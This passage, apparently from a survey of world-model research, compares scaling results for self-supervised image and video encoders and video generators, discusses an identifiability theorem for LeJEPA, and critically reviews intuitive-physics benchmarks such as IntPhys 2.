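Danijar Hafner, who led Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, is more optimistic. He believes the core framework for robotics is in place and that the remaining progress will come from data, computing power and refinement. Yet he says the main thing today's systems still lack is temporal abstraction, the ability to reason about long stretches of time without simulating every instant. Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft, also doesn't fit the usual division, because it learns from pixels but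 predicts in an abstract space.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, worries that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that LeCun, Bengio and Demis Hassabis all consider world models essential but disagree about how to build them. Mitchell accepts that compressed models of the world would be useful, but says it is unclear what they should include and whether they would produce general intelligence. She also thinks AI lacks metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it does and doesn't know. This overlaps with Bengio's demand that AI represent uncertainty explicitly, which a world model may or may not do, depending on its design.

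### Common ground and expectations for the next few years

Bengio and Tenenbaum are closest to LeCun in wanting compact, abstract models that support planning. Schmidhuber is closer to the scaling camp because he thinks the main ideas already exist. Yang's use of captioned video extends existing methods. Engineers could therefore add uncertainty, active data collection or language to models based on either pixels or abstract representations.

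If these researchers are right, larger models of both kinds will keep improving over the next few years on situations that resemble their training data, but they will still make confident mistakes when a planner tries something unfamiliar. Agents that choose their own experiments will learn more from an hour of robot time than agents that train on fixed recordings. Progress would come mainly from hybrids of the two approaches.

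The full version of this programme requires fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks, which Dupoux and two colleagues, including LeCun, think is "probably decades away". LeCun measures AI against children and animals, which learn in this way, so the estimate suggests that human-level AI by his standard will arrive well after 2031.

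## How vision models improve with more data and compute

Vision models trained with existing methods still improve with more parameters, data and compute, at least up to several billion parameters. How much they improve depends heavily on the test, and longer training makes some abilities worse. There is little evidence that latent prediction improves faster than pixel prediction. In *LeVJEPA* (2026), Kuhn, Maes and colleagues compared the two using the same videos and compute, and each did better on some tests.

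### Enlarging DINO

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters, up from 1.1 billion in DINOv2, the previous model in Meta's self-distillation series. Siméoni and colleagues selected 1.7 billion images from about 17 billion public Instagram images and trained the model for a million steps, with 4,096 images in each step.

Selecting the training images improved accuracy, especially at identifying species. In shorter runs of 200,000 steps, a model trained on the raw pool scored 70.1% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, while a model trained on the selected mix scored 87.0%. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, 84.8% against 87.2%. One selection method looked for images similar to those in existing research datasets, so some of the gain may come from making the training data more like the tests.

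Siméoni and colleagues also wanted good representations of individual patches, which a system needs for dense tasks such as segmentation (labelling every pixel) or estimating how far away each surface is. ImageNet accuracy rose throughout training, but segmentation scores peaked after about 200,000 steps, and the largest model's scores later fell below their early level. The patch representations had become more like the representation of the whole image, so the representations of a patch of grass and a patch of roof might begin to resemble each other. This happens only in models with more than about 300 million parameters, so it is a drawback of scaling.

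Gram anchoring, the phase they added to repair the damage, works on the similarities between patches. Let X hold the representations of an image's patches, each scaled to length one. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, then lists the similarity of every pair of patches. The added loss is

‖X_now X_nowᵀ − X_early X_earlyᵀ‖²,

where X_early comes from a copy of the model saved before the damage. If the early copy gave the grass and the roof a similarity of 0.1 and long training has raised it to 0.6, that entry adds 0.25 to the loss. The representations can keep changing as long as their similarities stay the same.

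Siméoni and colleagues began this phase only after one million training steps, and dense scores improved markedly within another 10,000. Copies of the model saved at steps 100,000 and 200,000 worked about equally well as anchors, but a copy from step 1,000,000 made the results worse. After this phase, a frozen DINOv3 reached a mean average precision of 66.1 on COCO, a standard object-detection test, ahead of specialised, fine-tuned systems.

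The old recipe was therefore enough for recognition, but dense features needed a new loss, Gram anchoring, whose effect may depend on the size of the network. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant of Gram anchoring that starts from a DINO checkpoint. In a base-size network, it made the same point much easier to match across views. In a large network, it did not consistently improve matching, but it made details of appearance easier to extract from the deep layers.

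Changing the training objective can also replace some scaling. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* that hiding patches at random wastes effort, because a network can fill in a patch of blank wall from its neighbours. Their method uses the slowly averaged copy of the network to locate the edges of objects, then hides the patches that contain those edges. The network has to predict each edge's distance and direction as well as the usual target.

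LingBot-Vision has one billion parameters but estimates depth in indoor scenes better than the largest DINOv3. A student with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate LingBot-Vision, does as well as DINOv3 with about 23 times fewer parameters. For depth estimation, the new objective helped more than a sevenfold increase in size. On segmentation, LingBot-Vision only equals other strong models, so its advantage may be narrow.

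### More images can make a model worse

Developers can spend extra compute on new images or on showing the model the same images again. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*. They trained iBOT models on seven image collections, keeping the total number of image views fixed while varying the number of different images. They tested each frozen encoder by giving each new image the most common label among the labelled images whose representations were closest to its own.

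A model trained on a random 1.5% of a collection of 51 million satellite tiles scored 92.2%, compared with 89.1% for one trained on the whole collection. Both runs used 200 million views in total, or about 270 views per tile for the small set and four for the full set. Small subsets also gave better results than the full set for another satellite collection and for video from head-mounted cameras. On ImageNet, however, halving the collection lowered the score by 4.7 points at 100 million views.

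Satellite tiles often show the same places, which explains why extra tiles add little but not why they do harm. Barseghyan and colleagues suggest that a smaller subset may leave out unhelpful images, but a random subset should contain about the same share of them. Part of the effect may come from how the representations are arranged rather than what information they hold. When a trained linear readout replaced the nearest-neighbour test, the small subset's lead fell from 3.1 points to 0.8. Each run used a single random seed, so some smaller differences could be due to chance.

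Longer training could hurt too. With all of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 65.3% at 50 million views to 67.4% at 100 million, then slipped to 66.3% at 400 million. To capture such patterns, Barseghyan and colleagues propose this law:

accuracy = L − A/C^α − B × [log(1 + U)]^β × [log(1 + R)]^γ

Here C is the total number of views, U is the number of different images seen, and R is how many times the model saw each one. L is a ceiling, and training runs determine the other constants. The last term lets the formula predict that a small subset can beat a large one, which the standard scaling laws cannot do.

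They fitted the law to runs of up to 50 million views and used it to predict longer ones. It was the most accurate of four laws on the three collections where small subsets did best. On ImageNet, it missed by an average of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for a simple law that uses only total views. Forecasters therefore can't yet extrapolate self-distillation as confidently as language-model loss.

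### Learning from images without their captions

Many systems that answer questions about images use an encoder trained with CLIP, a method that learns to match pictures with their captions. Self-supervised encoders used to do worse in these systems, but their developers had also trained them on fewer and different images. To test whether the training method or the images explained the gap, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, trained both kinds of encoder on the same two billion web images, at sizes from one to seven billion parameters. They froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model and tested the combined system on 16 sets of questions.

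CLIP mostly stopped improving at about three billion parameters. Fan and colleagues' self-supervised Web-DINO models, trained with the DINOv2 method, kept improving by roughly the same amount each time their size doubled, and overtook CLIP at five billion. This is good evidence that an existing self-supervised method benefits from scale. The gain also required varied data. When Fan and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, models with two or three billion parameters did no better than one with a billion.

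Much of the improvement was in reading text and charts, which web images often contain. When Fan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, its score on questions about text and charts rose from 26.8 to 40.4. Its average over all questions rose from 50.8 to 53.7, slightly above the 53.0 of a CLIP model of the same size. The number of image views was the same throughout. Their largest model, which had 3.5 times as many parameters and saw four times as many images, averaged 55.2. Selecting the data therefore raised the average about two-thirds as much as using roughly 14 times more compute.

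Fan and colleagues, who include LeCun, also trained masked autoencoders, which predict pixels, on the same images. These models had one to five billion parameters and improved with size much as Web-DINO did. They were better than Web-DINO at text and charts at every size, and worse on other questions. This makes sense because reading text, such as a receipt, depends on fine detail that a pixel predictor must reproduce and another encoder may drop.

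### Larger video encoders and changed objectives

V-JEPA 2 kept the original V-JEPA's objective and enlarged almost everything else. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists the percentage of correct answers for both models and for the paper's own generative model, NExT-Vid, all with frozen encoders.

| Test | V-JEPA, 630 million parameters | V-JEPA 2, 1 billion | NExT-Vid, 1.1 billion |
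|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects in photographs) | 75.9 | 84.6 | 81.4 |
| Kinetics-400 (everyday actions) | 82.0 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| Something-Something v2 (how people move objects) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Diving48 (types of dive) | 87.9 | 90.1 | 87.2 |

V-JEPA 2 improved on every test without a new objective, which supports the case for scaling. But parameters, data and training time all changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The largest gain was on ImageNet, and V-JEPA 2's training data included ImageNet's images without their labels. The gain in recognising motion, which matters more for a world model, was less than half as large.

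V-JEPA 2.1, by contrast, changed the objective by adding a loss on individual patches. This improved its dense features, as a new loss had done for DINOv3. When Kuhn and colleagues plotted the patch representations of one photograph, V-JEPA 2.1's clearly separated an animal from the furniture around it, while V-JEPA 2's did not.

Kuhn and colleagues trained LeVJEPA by applying the LeJEPA objective to video. For each 16-frame clip, they make several smaller, recoloured crops of the same frames, then discard 95% of the patches from the clip and from each crop. One encoder learns to give all these views similar representations, while SIGReg prevents collapse. Every view covers the same moments, so the model never has to predict what happens next. Despite its name, LeVJEPA is a view-matching model, not a JEPA in the narrow sense.

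LeVJEPA takes much less compute to train than V-JEPA 2. After 240 passes over the same videos, a base-size LeVJEPA came within one point of V-JEPA 2 on ImageNet, using 4.8 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations compared with V-JEPA 2's 36.4 × 10¹⁸. Kuhn and colleagues then gave both models and the pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 equal compute, which allowed LeVJEPA to make 1,085 passes.

| Model | Objective | ImageNet | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 |
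|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixel prediction | 53.4 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction | 51.6 | 42.5 | 40.7 |
| LeVJEPA | View matching | 61.0 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

LeVJEPA has a large lead on ImageNet but came last on the test that depends most on motion. Discarding patches may partly explain both results. In short training runs, raising the share of discarded patches from zero to 95% lifted ImageNet accuracy from 33.9% to 47.6%, but discarding more than 30% lowered scores on Something-Something v2. Kuhn and colleagues found that longer training recovered most of that loss. They also used ImageNet accuracy to guide many of LeVJEPA's design choices, while the rival models ran with their developers' recommended settings.

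LeVJEPA learned more about motion from video than it could have from still frames. Kuhn and colleagues trained DINOv2 on individual frames from the same videos with the same compute. DINOv2 scored higher than LeVJEPA on ImageNet (53.8% against 50.7%) but lower on Something-Something v2 (16.9% against 30.4%).

These experiments used only base-size encoders and a fifth of a standard video collection. A larger LeVJEPA trained on a much bigger collection reached 69.5% on ImageNet and 55.0% on Something-Something v2. V-JEPA 2 still scores far higher, but it is a larger model trained on far more data. We don't yet know whether LeVJEPA would remain as efficient at that scale.

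### Predicting pixels at larger scale

Pixel prediction also keeps improving with scale. João Carreira and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) that masked autoencoders trained on video kept improving from 20 million to 22 billion parameters. Their tests covered tracking points, estimating depth and estimating camera motion. Earlier studies had mostly tested recognizing objects and actions, where pixel predictors tend to do worse. Pixio also matches or beats DINOv3 models of similar scale on tasks such as depth estimation.

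NExT-Vid's results are less encouraging. Li and colleagues trained it on 2.4 million hours of video to generate each frame from partly hidden earlier ones. Its scores rose quickly over about the first 100 million clips, then slowly up to about 400 million. They rose again in a final phase of training, but that phase also used more frames per clip, so it's hard to tell how close the method was to its limit. Before the final phase, growing the model from 300 million to 600 million parameters helped much more than growing it from 600 million to 1.1 billion. The final phase widened the gap between the two larger models.

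NExT-Vid generates frames in a compressed form, and an extra loss term trains it to predict representations from a slowly updated copy of its encoder. In short trial runs, Li and colleagues changed only the generation target. Averaged over ImageNet and Something-Something v2, the model scored 68.0 when it generated pixels and 67.9 when it generated the representations of SigLIP 2, an encoder trained with captions. Two compressed formats scored 69.5 and 63.3. In this design, choosing a good compressed format mattered more than choosing between pixels and abstract targets, though all the variants may have benefited from the extra loss term.

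Yang's action-conditioned video generators ranged from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and their gains showed no sign of levelling off. They were trained on about 40 billion tokens (units of compressed video), a tenth of GPT-3's pretraining data. According to the notes in *World Modeling Workshop 2026*, two measures of how closely the generated frames resembled the real ones also kept improving as the models grew. The paper was still in preparation when Yang described the models at Mila. These models are closer to world models than most in this comparison because they predict the results of actions, but resemblance to real frames is a weak test of whether they understand those results.

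### A scaling law for driving video

Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, measured scaling more precisely. They trained video generators more than 200 times, at sizes from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, on 5,500 hours of footage from cars. The models generate compressed frames, and the loss measures how well they turn noise into such frames. At each size, the loss closely followed

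L(D) = L₀ + A × D^(−α),

where D is the number of clips seen, in tens of millions, and α averaged 0.74. L₀ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, and the second term is the reducible loss. Doubling D multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.74), or about 0.60, so it removes about 40% of it.

For the model with 1.1 billion parameters, L₀ is 0.078, A is 0.0050 and α is 0.71. The law gives a loss of 0.0830 after 10 million clips, 0.0811 after 20 million and 0.0799 after 40 million. The loss never falls below L₀, however long training lasts, and with this method and data, only a larger model lowers L₀. A model with 135 million parameters has an L₀ of 0.092, so even with unlimited training, its loss would stay above what the larger model reaches after 10 million clips.

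After 10 million clips, the loss also depends on size:

L(N) = 0.0595 + 0.1041 × N^(−0.2125),

where N is the number of parameters in millions. Besnier and colleagues point out that loss falls much faster with training than with size, since 0.74 is a far larger exponent than 0.21. This is true for a developer who can't enlarge the model, but it is easy to misread. By these two laws, doubling the training of the 1.1-billion-parameter model would lower its loss by about 0.0019, while doubling its size would lower it by about 0.0032. Both cost roughly twice the compute. The smaller exponent applies to a much larger amount of reducible loss.

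To test their forecasts, the researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters. They had predicted a loss of 0.0753 after about 10 million clips and measured 0.0781 after 12 million, an error of 3.6%. That percentage understates the miss, because most of the loss would remain whatever the size of the model. They had predicted an improvement of 0.0075 over the 1.1-billion-parameter model's loss of 0.0828 and got 0.0047, about five-eighths of it, so the result supports the direction of the forecast more than its size. According to the curve they later fitted to the 9-billion-parameter model, it would need about 160 million clips to reach 0.0753. They think the gap is probably because they had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable.

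Repeating video raised the loss less than one might expect. When Besnier and colleagues trained a base-size model on 55 hours of video instead of 5,500 and repeated it nearly 200 times, the loss rose from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They call this much repetition harmless, although the increase of 0.0041 is nearly as large as the improvement they got from growing the model from 1.1 billion to 9 billion parameters.

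### Why a lower loss need not mean more abstraction

A video generator's loss adds up errors of every kind, so a larger model can lower it by drawing ripples better without getting better at predicting which objects sink. The scaling curve would look the same if the model had improved at both.

Consecutive video frames are so similar that a model can predict most of the next frame by copying the previous one. Li and colleagues let a simplified version of NExT-Vid see the earlier frames in full, which made prediction easier, but its frozen encoder scored only 31.0% on ImageNet. When they hid parts of those frames, the encoder scored 75.0%.

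The driving models also improved more in realism than in control. Besnier and colleagues fine-tuned two of them to follow a given path, then estimated the car's path from the videos they generated. The model with 9 billion parameters produced much more realistic images than the one with 1.1 billion, and one measure of their difference from real images was a third lower. But its average error in the car's position was barely smaller, at 3.84 metres compared with 3.92 for the smaller model. Part of this error may come from the method used to estimate the paths.

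Before that fine-tuning, when the models had to guess the car's motion from a single frame, the error was 4.02 metres for the larger model and 4.90 for the smaller, so the larger model had learned more about how cars usually move. But knowing the intended path then reduced its error by only 0.18 metres, compared with 0.98 for the smaller one. A world model has to respond to actions, and the larger model responded less despite its lower loss. Besnier and colleagues found that another input tended to outweigh the path in the larger model, which better fine-tuning might fix.

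The loss of a latent predictor is no easier to interpret, since collapse lowers it too. Even without collapse, an encoder can become abstract by discarding useful information. In *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization*, Baade, Sargent and colleagues (2026) argue that a few bits of information can be enough to satisfy contrastive learning and LeJEPA, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to record the rest. For example, a contrastive encoder distinguishing 4,096 images needs only 12 bits per image, since 2¹² = 4,096. It might record the type of object but not where everything is.

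Their alternative uses a generative model to train the encoder. The generative model estimates how much easier one part of an image, y, is to predict when another part, x, is visible:

log p(y given x) − log p(y)

If seeing a car's bonnet raises the probability of a wheel from 1% to 40%, the natural log of that 40-fold increase is about 3.7. The encoder learns representations of the two parts whose dot product equals that number. For unrelated details the number is zero, so the encoder need not record them.

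Baade and colleagues wanted representations that make it easier to train an image generator. They estimate from their scaling curves that their method would match DINOv2 at this task on ImageNet with a seventh of the compute. This suggests that predicting raw data can supply the training signal for an abstract representation, so researchers don't have to choose between the two. The result doesn't show whether the representations would help a robot plan.

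### Comparing latent and pixel prediction fairly

To show that latent prediction improves faster, researchers would need to train both kinds of model at several sizes, with the same data and compute, and test them with the same readout. The available comparisons meet only some of these conditions.

| Comparison | Same data? | Same compute? | Sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO and masked autoencoders (Fan and colleagues) | Yes | No, same number of images | 1 to 5 billion | Both improve; pixels better at text and charts, Web-DINO at the rest |
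| V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, equal passes (Kuhn and colleagues) | Yes | No | Small, base and large | V-JEPA 2 ahead on ImageNet |
| V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2, equal compute (Kuhn and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Base | VideoMAEv2 ahead on two tests of three |
| V-JEPA 2 and NExT-Vid (Li and colleagues) | No | No | About 1 billion | V-JEPA 2 ahead on all four tests |

Kuhn and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 beat VideoMAEv2 on ImageNet when both models made the same number of passes over the data, but VideoMAEv2 did better when both used the same amount of compute, because each of its passes uses less. A lab with little data but plenty of processors could reasonably prefer V-JEPA 2, while a lab with plenty of data but few processors could prefer VideoMAEv2. This matters for robotics, where recordings of actions are scarce.

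Web-DINO and the masked autoencoders were trained on the same number of images but not with the same compute. For each image, the DINOv2 method processes ten crops, while a masked autoencoder's encoder usually processes only a quarter of the patches. Web-DINO also combines view matching with predicting masked patches, so it is not a pure latent predictor. This comparison is still the best evidence on rates of improvement because it covers several large model sizes, and it shows no clear advantage for either objective.

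The readout can also change the ranking. In the equal-compute comparison, V-JEPA 2 won only on Kinetics-400, where Kuhn and colleagues used a linear readout. They used a more flexible readout for the other two tests. V-JEPA 2 may have learned more about everyday actions, or it may only have represented what it learned in a form that a linear readout can use more easily.

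## Whether learned representations capture how the world works

An encoder's training loss can fall without the encoder learning the variables behind a scene, such as an object's position and speed. Theorists have proved that one training objective recovers such variables, but only in an idealised world far simpler than everyday scenes. Experimenters have used richer scenes to test whether trained models can tell possible events from impossible ones, and whether generated videos follow physical laws. Their results depend heavily on the scoring method.

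### A theorem about hidden variables

Suppose a scene has two hidden variables, the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp. An unknown process turns them into an image, and an encoder turns the image into a representation. Identifiability is a guarantee that training recovers the variables, up to a stated transformation, even though the encoder receives only the image.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved the first such guarantee for a JEPA. It covers LeJEPA, which pulls the representations of successive views together while keeping their overall distribution Gaussian. They consider worlds that meet three conditions:

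- the hidden variables are independent of one another;
- their distribution stays the same over time;
- each variable's next value is a function of its present value plus independent noise.

For the main result, each variable z must also follow a bell curve and change according to

z′ = r × z + √(1 − r²) × noise,

where r is the correlation between successive states. In such a world, the encoder with the lowest possible loss recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection. Its two outputs might be (position + brightness)/√2 and (position − brightness)/√2, which a linear readout can easily untangle. The representation also changes over time by the same rule as the world.

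To see why, take r = 0.9 and compare three features an encoder could compute from one variable, each scaled to have variance one. The average squared distance between a feature's successive values is then 2 × (1 − their correlation).

| Feature | Correlation between successive states | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, z | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Degree two, (z² − 1)/√2 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Degree three, (z³ − 3z)/√6 | 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 | 0.54 |

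The linear feature has the lowest loss, and any curvature increases the loss. For example, a feature with 80% of its variance from the linear part and 20% from the degree-two part has a correlation of 0.882 and a loss of 0.236. The Gaussian condition prevents collapse and stops the encoder from outputting the same variable twice. A rotation changes neither the correlations nor the Gaussian shape, so training can't remove it.

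Klindt and his co-authors also proved that, among worlds that meet the three conditions, only those with Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. With other distributions, the feature that changes most slowly still rises whenever the underlying variable rises, but not necessarily at a constant rate. A robot's encoder could then get the order of an arm's positions right but the distances between them wrong.

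The theorem supports LeJEPA in particular less than the paper's title suggests, because the recovery proof needs only that the outputs be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which an older method, VICReg, also enforces. In simulations with up to 2,048 hidden variables, a linear readout explained over 99.9% of their variance with either method. With InfoNCE, a contrastive method, the figure dropped to about 73%, which Klindt and colleagues attribute to a setting they held fixed.

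Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, argue that LeJEPA's regulariser is nevertheless different in kind from VICReg's. VICReg raises only an upper bound on the information in the representation, so the information itself may not increase. This worry is reasonable, but they ran no experiments, and the two methods performed almost equally well in the simulations.

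The theorem also doesn't compare latent prediction with pixel prediction. It proves that one method without a decoder can recover a world's variables, but a pixel predictor might recover them too.

### How real scenes break the assumptions

A lamp's state is either on or off, so it doesn't follow a bell curve. A cup and its saucer usually move together, so their positions aren't independent. The cup sits still for hours and then moves half a metre when somebody picks it up, so its motion isn't a steady drift with a little noise. If the cup is hidden behind a kettle, no encoder can recover its position from that frame alone.

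Klindt and colleagues tested a milder violation on a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from the Gaussian process in the theorem, a linear readout explained up to 95% of the variance in the joint angles. When they instead used pairs of frames from an arm reaching for targets, the joint angles explained at most half of the variance in the representation. With consecutive frames, a linear readout could recover one joint angle fairly well (71%) and the other not at all. The arm and renderer were the same, so the difference came from how the data was collected. They suggest collecting pretraining data through something like random exploration, which is easier in a simulator than in a house, where random movements could break things.

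Variables that change at different speeds cause another problem, because the theorem gives every variable the same r. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel, which uses LeJEPA's regulariser, on a simulated game of Pong. Its representation kept the slowly changing score but lost the ball completely. Tuning the settings recovered most of the ball's position in Pong, but the ball in a golf game was still almost entirely missing.

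The theorem may explain why the encoder failed to record the ball. If the score has a correlation of 0.99 between frames and the ball's position has one of 0.9, a degree-ten function of the score has a correlation of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, slightly higher than the ball's. The encoder had 192 outputs for six hidden variables, so it could have filled the spare ones with such functions before recording the ball. This can only be part of the explanation, because LeWorldModel also has a predictor. Karmann and colleagues added a loss term that makes pairs of representations predict what changed between frames, and the encoder then recorded the ball in both games.

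Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind photographs, so Klindt and colleagues tested whether a linear readout could detect labelled factors such as pose and background. LeJEPA averaged 67.7%, compared with 58.9% for DINO trained on the same images and 55.5% for raw pixels. This lead is respectable, but the result is far from the near-perfect recovery in simulations.

### Separating the cup from the knife

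A representation that recovers the underlying variables perfectly up to a rotation can still mix them. Suppose a robot has to slide a cup left without disturbing a knife. If each number in its representation combines the two objects' positions, a controller that changes one number moves both objects. No test of the representation's distribution can detect this mixing, because rotating an isotropic Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged.

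*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gets the missing information from how the observations depend on each variable. Say the cup's position affects three measurements and the knife's position affects two others. If the representation keeps the positions separate, there are five dependencies. If it mixes them, each of the two mixtures affects all five measurements, which makes ten. DSReg estimates these dependencies from the data and searches for the rotation with the fewest.

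Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers every variable, though not its sign or its place in the list, as long as no two variables affect exactly the same set of measurements. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another, so a lamp that changes every pixel doesn't prevent recovery of the cup's position. They also assume a technical condition that rules out exact cancellations. The method needs no decoder and works on an encoder that has already been trained.

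This is an advance for controllers that act on one variable at a time. However, DSReg starts from a representation that is already correct up to a rotation, so it depends on the same Gaussian assumptions. It also can't recover an object that the encoder has left out, such as a ball. Zheng and colleagues tested it only on simulated and rendered scenes, where it matched a method that used the true labels.

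### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists show infants possible and impossible events and measure how long they look at each. Computer scientists have adapted this method to test models, using prediction error in place of looking time. They split a video into short windows, have the model predict the later frames of each window from the earlier ones, and average the errors into a score they call surprise. The model is correct on a matched pair of videos if the impossible one gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

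Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, reported that V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple rendered scenes in which, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other tests. The pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 scored close to untrained networks. V-JEPA did best on whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape, but it was no better than an untrained network on collisions.

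These results seemed to strongly support LeCun, who co-wrote the paper. But later in 2025, a Meta group that included some of the same researchers published a harder test. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses photorealistic scenes and moving cameras, and hides objects for longer.

| Model, as tested in 2025 | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 98.3% | 53.8% |
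| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | Compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| People | | | 96.4% |

Cosmos, a video generator that works in the compressed space of an autoencoder, did nearly as well as V-JEPA 2 on the original IntPhys. So abstract targets weren't necessary for a high score there, although they may have helped.

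Most of these models scored close to chance on IntPhys 2. The main set has 506 pairs, so a guesser's score would vary by about 2.2 percentage points from one attempt to the next. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. The best of twelve independent guessers would average about 53.6%, almost exactly what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored. Runs of one model aren't independent, so picking the best one raises the score by less than this. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is probably a real effect, but its 56.4% in a single run on a separate set of only 172 pairs isn't clearly above chance.

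The choice of settings may also explain some of the earlier success. For each physical property, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of frames that gave each model its highest score. *Time-JEPA* (2026) tested V-JEPA on GRASP with one fixed setting and reported 50.7%, compared with the earlier 66%. The two studies may have used slightly different versions of the model, but a 15-point gap is still worrying.

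### What the surprise score measures

A model can have a high prediction error for reasons unrelated to physics. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted V-JEPA's error frame by frame and found nearly the same curve for the possible and impossible versions of a scene, so the difference between their average errors is often noise.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) designed an experiment to separate physics from motion. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In half of the videos the sphere stopped at the height of the platform, and in the other half it kept falling. A real sphere would stop on the platform and fall through the hole, so each motion was normal in one scene and impossible in the other.

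V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the sphere stopped than when it kept falling, both over the hole and on the platform. Over the hole, where the sphere should fall, this looked like an understanding of gravity. But the model also had a lower average error for a sphere passing through the solid platform than for one landing on it normally. When Hristov and colleagues set a single error threshold for calling a video impossible, they wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every normal landing.

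IntPhys 2 guards against this problem by using each motion once as a possible event and once as an impossible one. A model that reacted only to the motion would score exactly 50%. V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5% therefore suggests that it is slightly sensitive to physics and much more sensitive to other things. In another experiment, replacing a clip with a single repeated frame usually raised the prediction error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, although a still image should be the easiest video to predict.

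World models that take actions as input do somewhat better. Hristov and colleagues found that three of them made larger errors when given the wrong action, so these models use the action. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reported higher surprise when an object suddenly jumped to a random place than when nothing unusual happened. But *Two Actions from One State* (2026) found that, in a simulated pair of rooms, that model reacted only 1.3 times as strongly to a jump as to a harmless change of colour. The paper's model, Fork-JEPA, learns from pairs of futures that follow different actions from the same state. Fork-JEPA's ratio was 7.5 in the two rooms and about 3 in two tasks that involved moving objects.

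Another option is to ignore the prediction error and train a readout on the frozen encoder to label events as possible or impossible. On IntPhys 2, Hristov and colleagues' linear readout scored 57.9% with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% with the pixel predictor VideoMAEv2. With both models, the same kind of readout identified changes in colour and brightness almost perfectly, though these changes affected the deeper layers less. A shift in hue moved V-JEPA 2's first-layer representation by 57% of the typical distance between two unrelated videos, but its last-layer representation by 8%. VideoMAEv2 showed the same trend, so both objectives produce some abstraction while keeping information about appearance.

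Punzo, Caselli and colleagues got a different ranking in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026). They counted a scene as correct only if both physically possible clips scored above both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. With a flexible readout, the original VideoMAE reached 73.9%, V-JEPA 2 66.0% and the video generator LTX-Video 48.4%. On a different set of matched videos, V-JEPA came first at 95.0%, ahead of VideoMAE at 91.9%.

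These scores are far above chance, so the encoders contain information that helps distinguish possible events from impossible ones. But the readout was trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, and it may have learned how those particular videos break the laws of physics. The IntPhys 2 ranking is also based on only 51 test scenes. With a linear readout, Punzo and colleagues found that VideoMAEv2 scored higher than V-JEPA 2, the opposite of Hristov and colleagues' result.

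The most awkward evidence for both camps comes from image encoders that were never trained on video. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) ran these encoders on each frame of a video and measured how jerkily the representation moved from one frame to the next. Four encoders scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on IntPhys 2, slightly above V-JEPA 2, although they had no training on physics and can't have learned how objects move. The measure is also the same when a video runs backwards, so a shattered glass reassembling itself would score as just as plausible as a glass breaking.

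Internò and colleagues report 93.3% for the four encoders combined, close to the human score, but this figure needs further checks before it can be treated as a detection rate. If four encoders were each right about 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right roughly 65% of the time, while at least one encoder would be right about 97% of the time. The reported figure looks more like the share of videos that at least one encoder gets right, which can't be used to judge a new video without already knowing which encoder to trust.

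### Video generators and physical laws

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (November 2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance tested whether video generators learn physical laws. They trained generators from scratch on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to simple equations. Because they controlled the training data, they knew exactly which situations were new to the generators.

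The generators were almost perfect at speeds within the training range, but their errors were about ten times larger outside it. Neither more data nor larger models fixed this. A system that had learned that distance equals speed times time would have been accurate at the new speeds too. The generators seemed instead to copy the most similar training example, matching colour before shape. For example, a generator trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a blue ball into a square.

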